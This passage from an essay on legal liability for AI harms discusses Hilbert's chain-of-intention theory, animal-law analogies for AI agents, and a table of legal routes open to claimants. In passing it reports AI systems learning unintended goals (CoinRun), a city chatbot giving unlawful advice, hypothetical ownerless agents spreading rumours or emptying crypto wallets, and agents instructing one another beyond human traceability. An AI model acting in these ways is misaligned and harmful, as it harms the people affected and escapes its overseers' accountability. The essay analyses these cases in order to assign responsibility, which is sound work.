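For each layer, Hilbert would ask whether the choice is attributable to the defendant, whether it caused a foreseeable harm, and what share of responsibility follows. He grades the fault by the levels in the Model Penal Code or their equivalents in civil law. He treats a language model as a die with an enormous number of faces, whose makers chose the odds of the words but not the words themselves. The manufacturer of a die with only one face intends the number that comes up, while the manufacturer of an ordinary die intends the range of possible numbers but none in particular, and may be reckless or negligent if some rolls are dangerous.

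The table is a good guide to whom to question, and it makes it hard for the vendor and the city to shift blame onto each other. Hilbert's claim that the chain of human intention never breaks in current systems is less convincing. The CoinRun agents, for instance, learned a goal that their makers had not chosen. Hilbert can correctly answer that the makers chose the training levels that caused this, but that means they caused the behaviour and were perhaps careless, not that they intended it. His own standard for liability is that intentional decisions made a *category* of harm foreseeable, which is much closer to negligence than to the purpose that *Feeney* requires.

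He also overstates one of his cases. He writes that *Mobley v. Workday* held a company liable as a principal for the AI it used in recruitment. The 2024 ruling only allowed the claim to proceed, on the theory that Workday, which supplied the screening software, was an agent of the employers. (Hilbert discloses that he has given expert evidence in litigation about social media algorithms and AI.)

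Hilbert's practical suggestions don't depend on the unbroken chain. When several companies contribute to one system, each could be liable for a share unless it proves otherwise, as in American law on cleaning up pollution. Or an industry could pay into a common fund. The US vaccine compensation fund pays about 60% of its awards through settlements in which the government makes no finding that a vaccine caused the injury. For opaque models, he would presume a defect when a system causes a foreseeable type of harm, and let the company rebut this by showing that it took adequate care and had no reasonable safer design. The new EU directive already contains a milder version of this presumption.

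Others look to the law on animals, which pursue goals and do damage but are not punished for it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests adapting England's Animals Act 1971. Under the Act, the keeper of an animal of a dangerous species is liable for the damage it does, whatever the keeper's state of mind. For other species, the keeper is generally liable only for harm linked to unusual characteristics that the keeper knew about. The paper acknowledges that this is difficult to extend to AI agents, because if they misbehave rarely and at random, a user may have no way to know that a particular one is dangerous.

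Jordi Weinstock of Harvard Law School has developed a similar idea with Jonathan Zittrain and Joshua Joseph. In a 2026 Harvard Gazette interview, *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf*, he sorts AI agents by how dangerous they are and how far they answer to an owner. An airline's chatbot that offers a discount by mistake is a Pomeranian, and a military system is a pit bull. An ownerless agent that spreads rumours about a programmer is a fox, and one that empties people's cryptocurrency wallets is a wolf. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* classes New York City's MyCity chatbot as a Pomeranian. The chatbot told business owners that they could take a cut of workers' tips and serve cheese that a rat had nibbled. Under this scheme, the public agency behind it was responsible for correcting the errors and compensating anyone they harmed, but no court ever ruled on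 the errors.

Weinstock worries most that thousands of layers of agents could instruct one another until nobody can connect the harm to a person. Hilbert thinks the added layers would lengthen the chain between person and harm but not break it. Both may be right, since a connection can exist even if no claimant can prove it. Weinstock's remedies include digital "dog tags" that identify an agent's owner and permissions, industry-funded insurance pools, and possibly a form of incorporation that would let people sue the agent itself.

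Public-stability systems rarely raise that problem, because their owners are known. The city's planner is like a pit bull in that it can do harm, here by keeping patients from hospital, and it has an owner, the city. The animal analogy is useful here mainly because of how it treats warnings. An owner who learns that a dog bites can't go on treating it as harmless, and a city that has read the hospital's letter is in a similar position. A score on Chiappetta and Mahari's test could also help show how closely a careful owner would have supervised the planner.

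### Choosing a route

A claimant can often pursue several routes together, and the strongest evidence of intent doesn't always lead to the best remedy. The city's patients would probably do best with negligence or, in the EU, product liability. The households would do better to challenge the procedure or the legal basis for the holds, and to keep the evidence of hardship for a claim or prosecution that requires it. In many countries, negligence claims against public bodies are harder to win because courts limit the duty of care that governments owe when they make policy.

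| Route | What to prove | Against whom | Main evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal prosecution | A specific offence and the fault it requires | Officials, vendor staff, sometimes a company | Warnings they received, forecasts they read, emails | Fine or prison |
| US equal protection | The city acted partly "because of" harm to a protected group | The city or its officials | History of the decision, changes to weights, statements | Court order, sometimes damages |
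| Programmer's knowledge, as in *Quoine* | Someone wrote or ran the program to exploit a type of mistake | The party that used the program | Code, design notes, what they learned before the contract | Contract set aside |
| Negligence | A duty of care, a failure to meet it, and resulting harm | Vendor, and the city where the law allows | Tests, complaints, safer alternatives | Compensation |
| US due process | Benefits stopped without a fair procedure | The public body | Notices, error rates, appeal records | Hearing, restored payments, sometimes damages |
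| EU AI Act bans | A banned practice, judged in some cases by objective or effect | Provider or deployer | Tests of the system, logs, instructions for use | Withdrawal of the system, fines |
| Right to private life, as in SyRI | An intrusion without adequate justification or safeguards | The state | The legislation, and what the state won't disclose | Legislation set aside |
| EU product liability | A defect, a covered type of damage and a causal link | Manufacturer, importer or substantial modifier | Medical records, disclosed documents, legal presumptions | Compensation |
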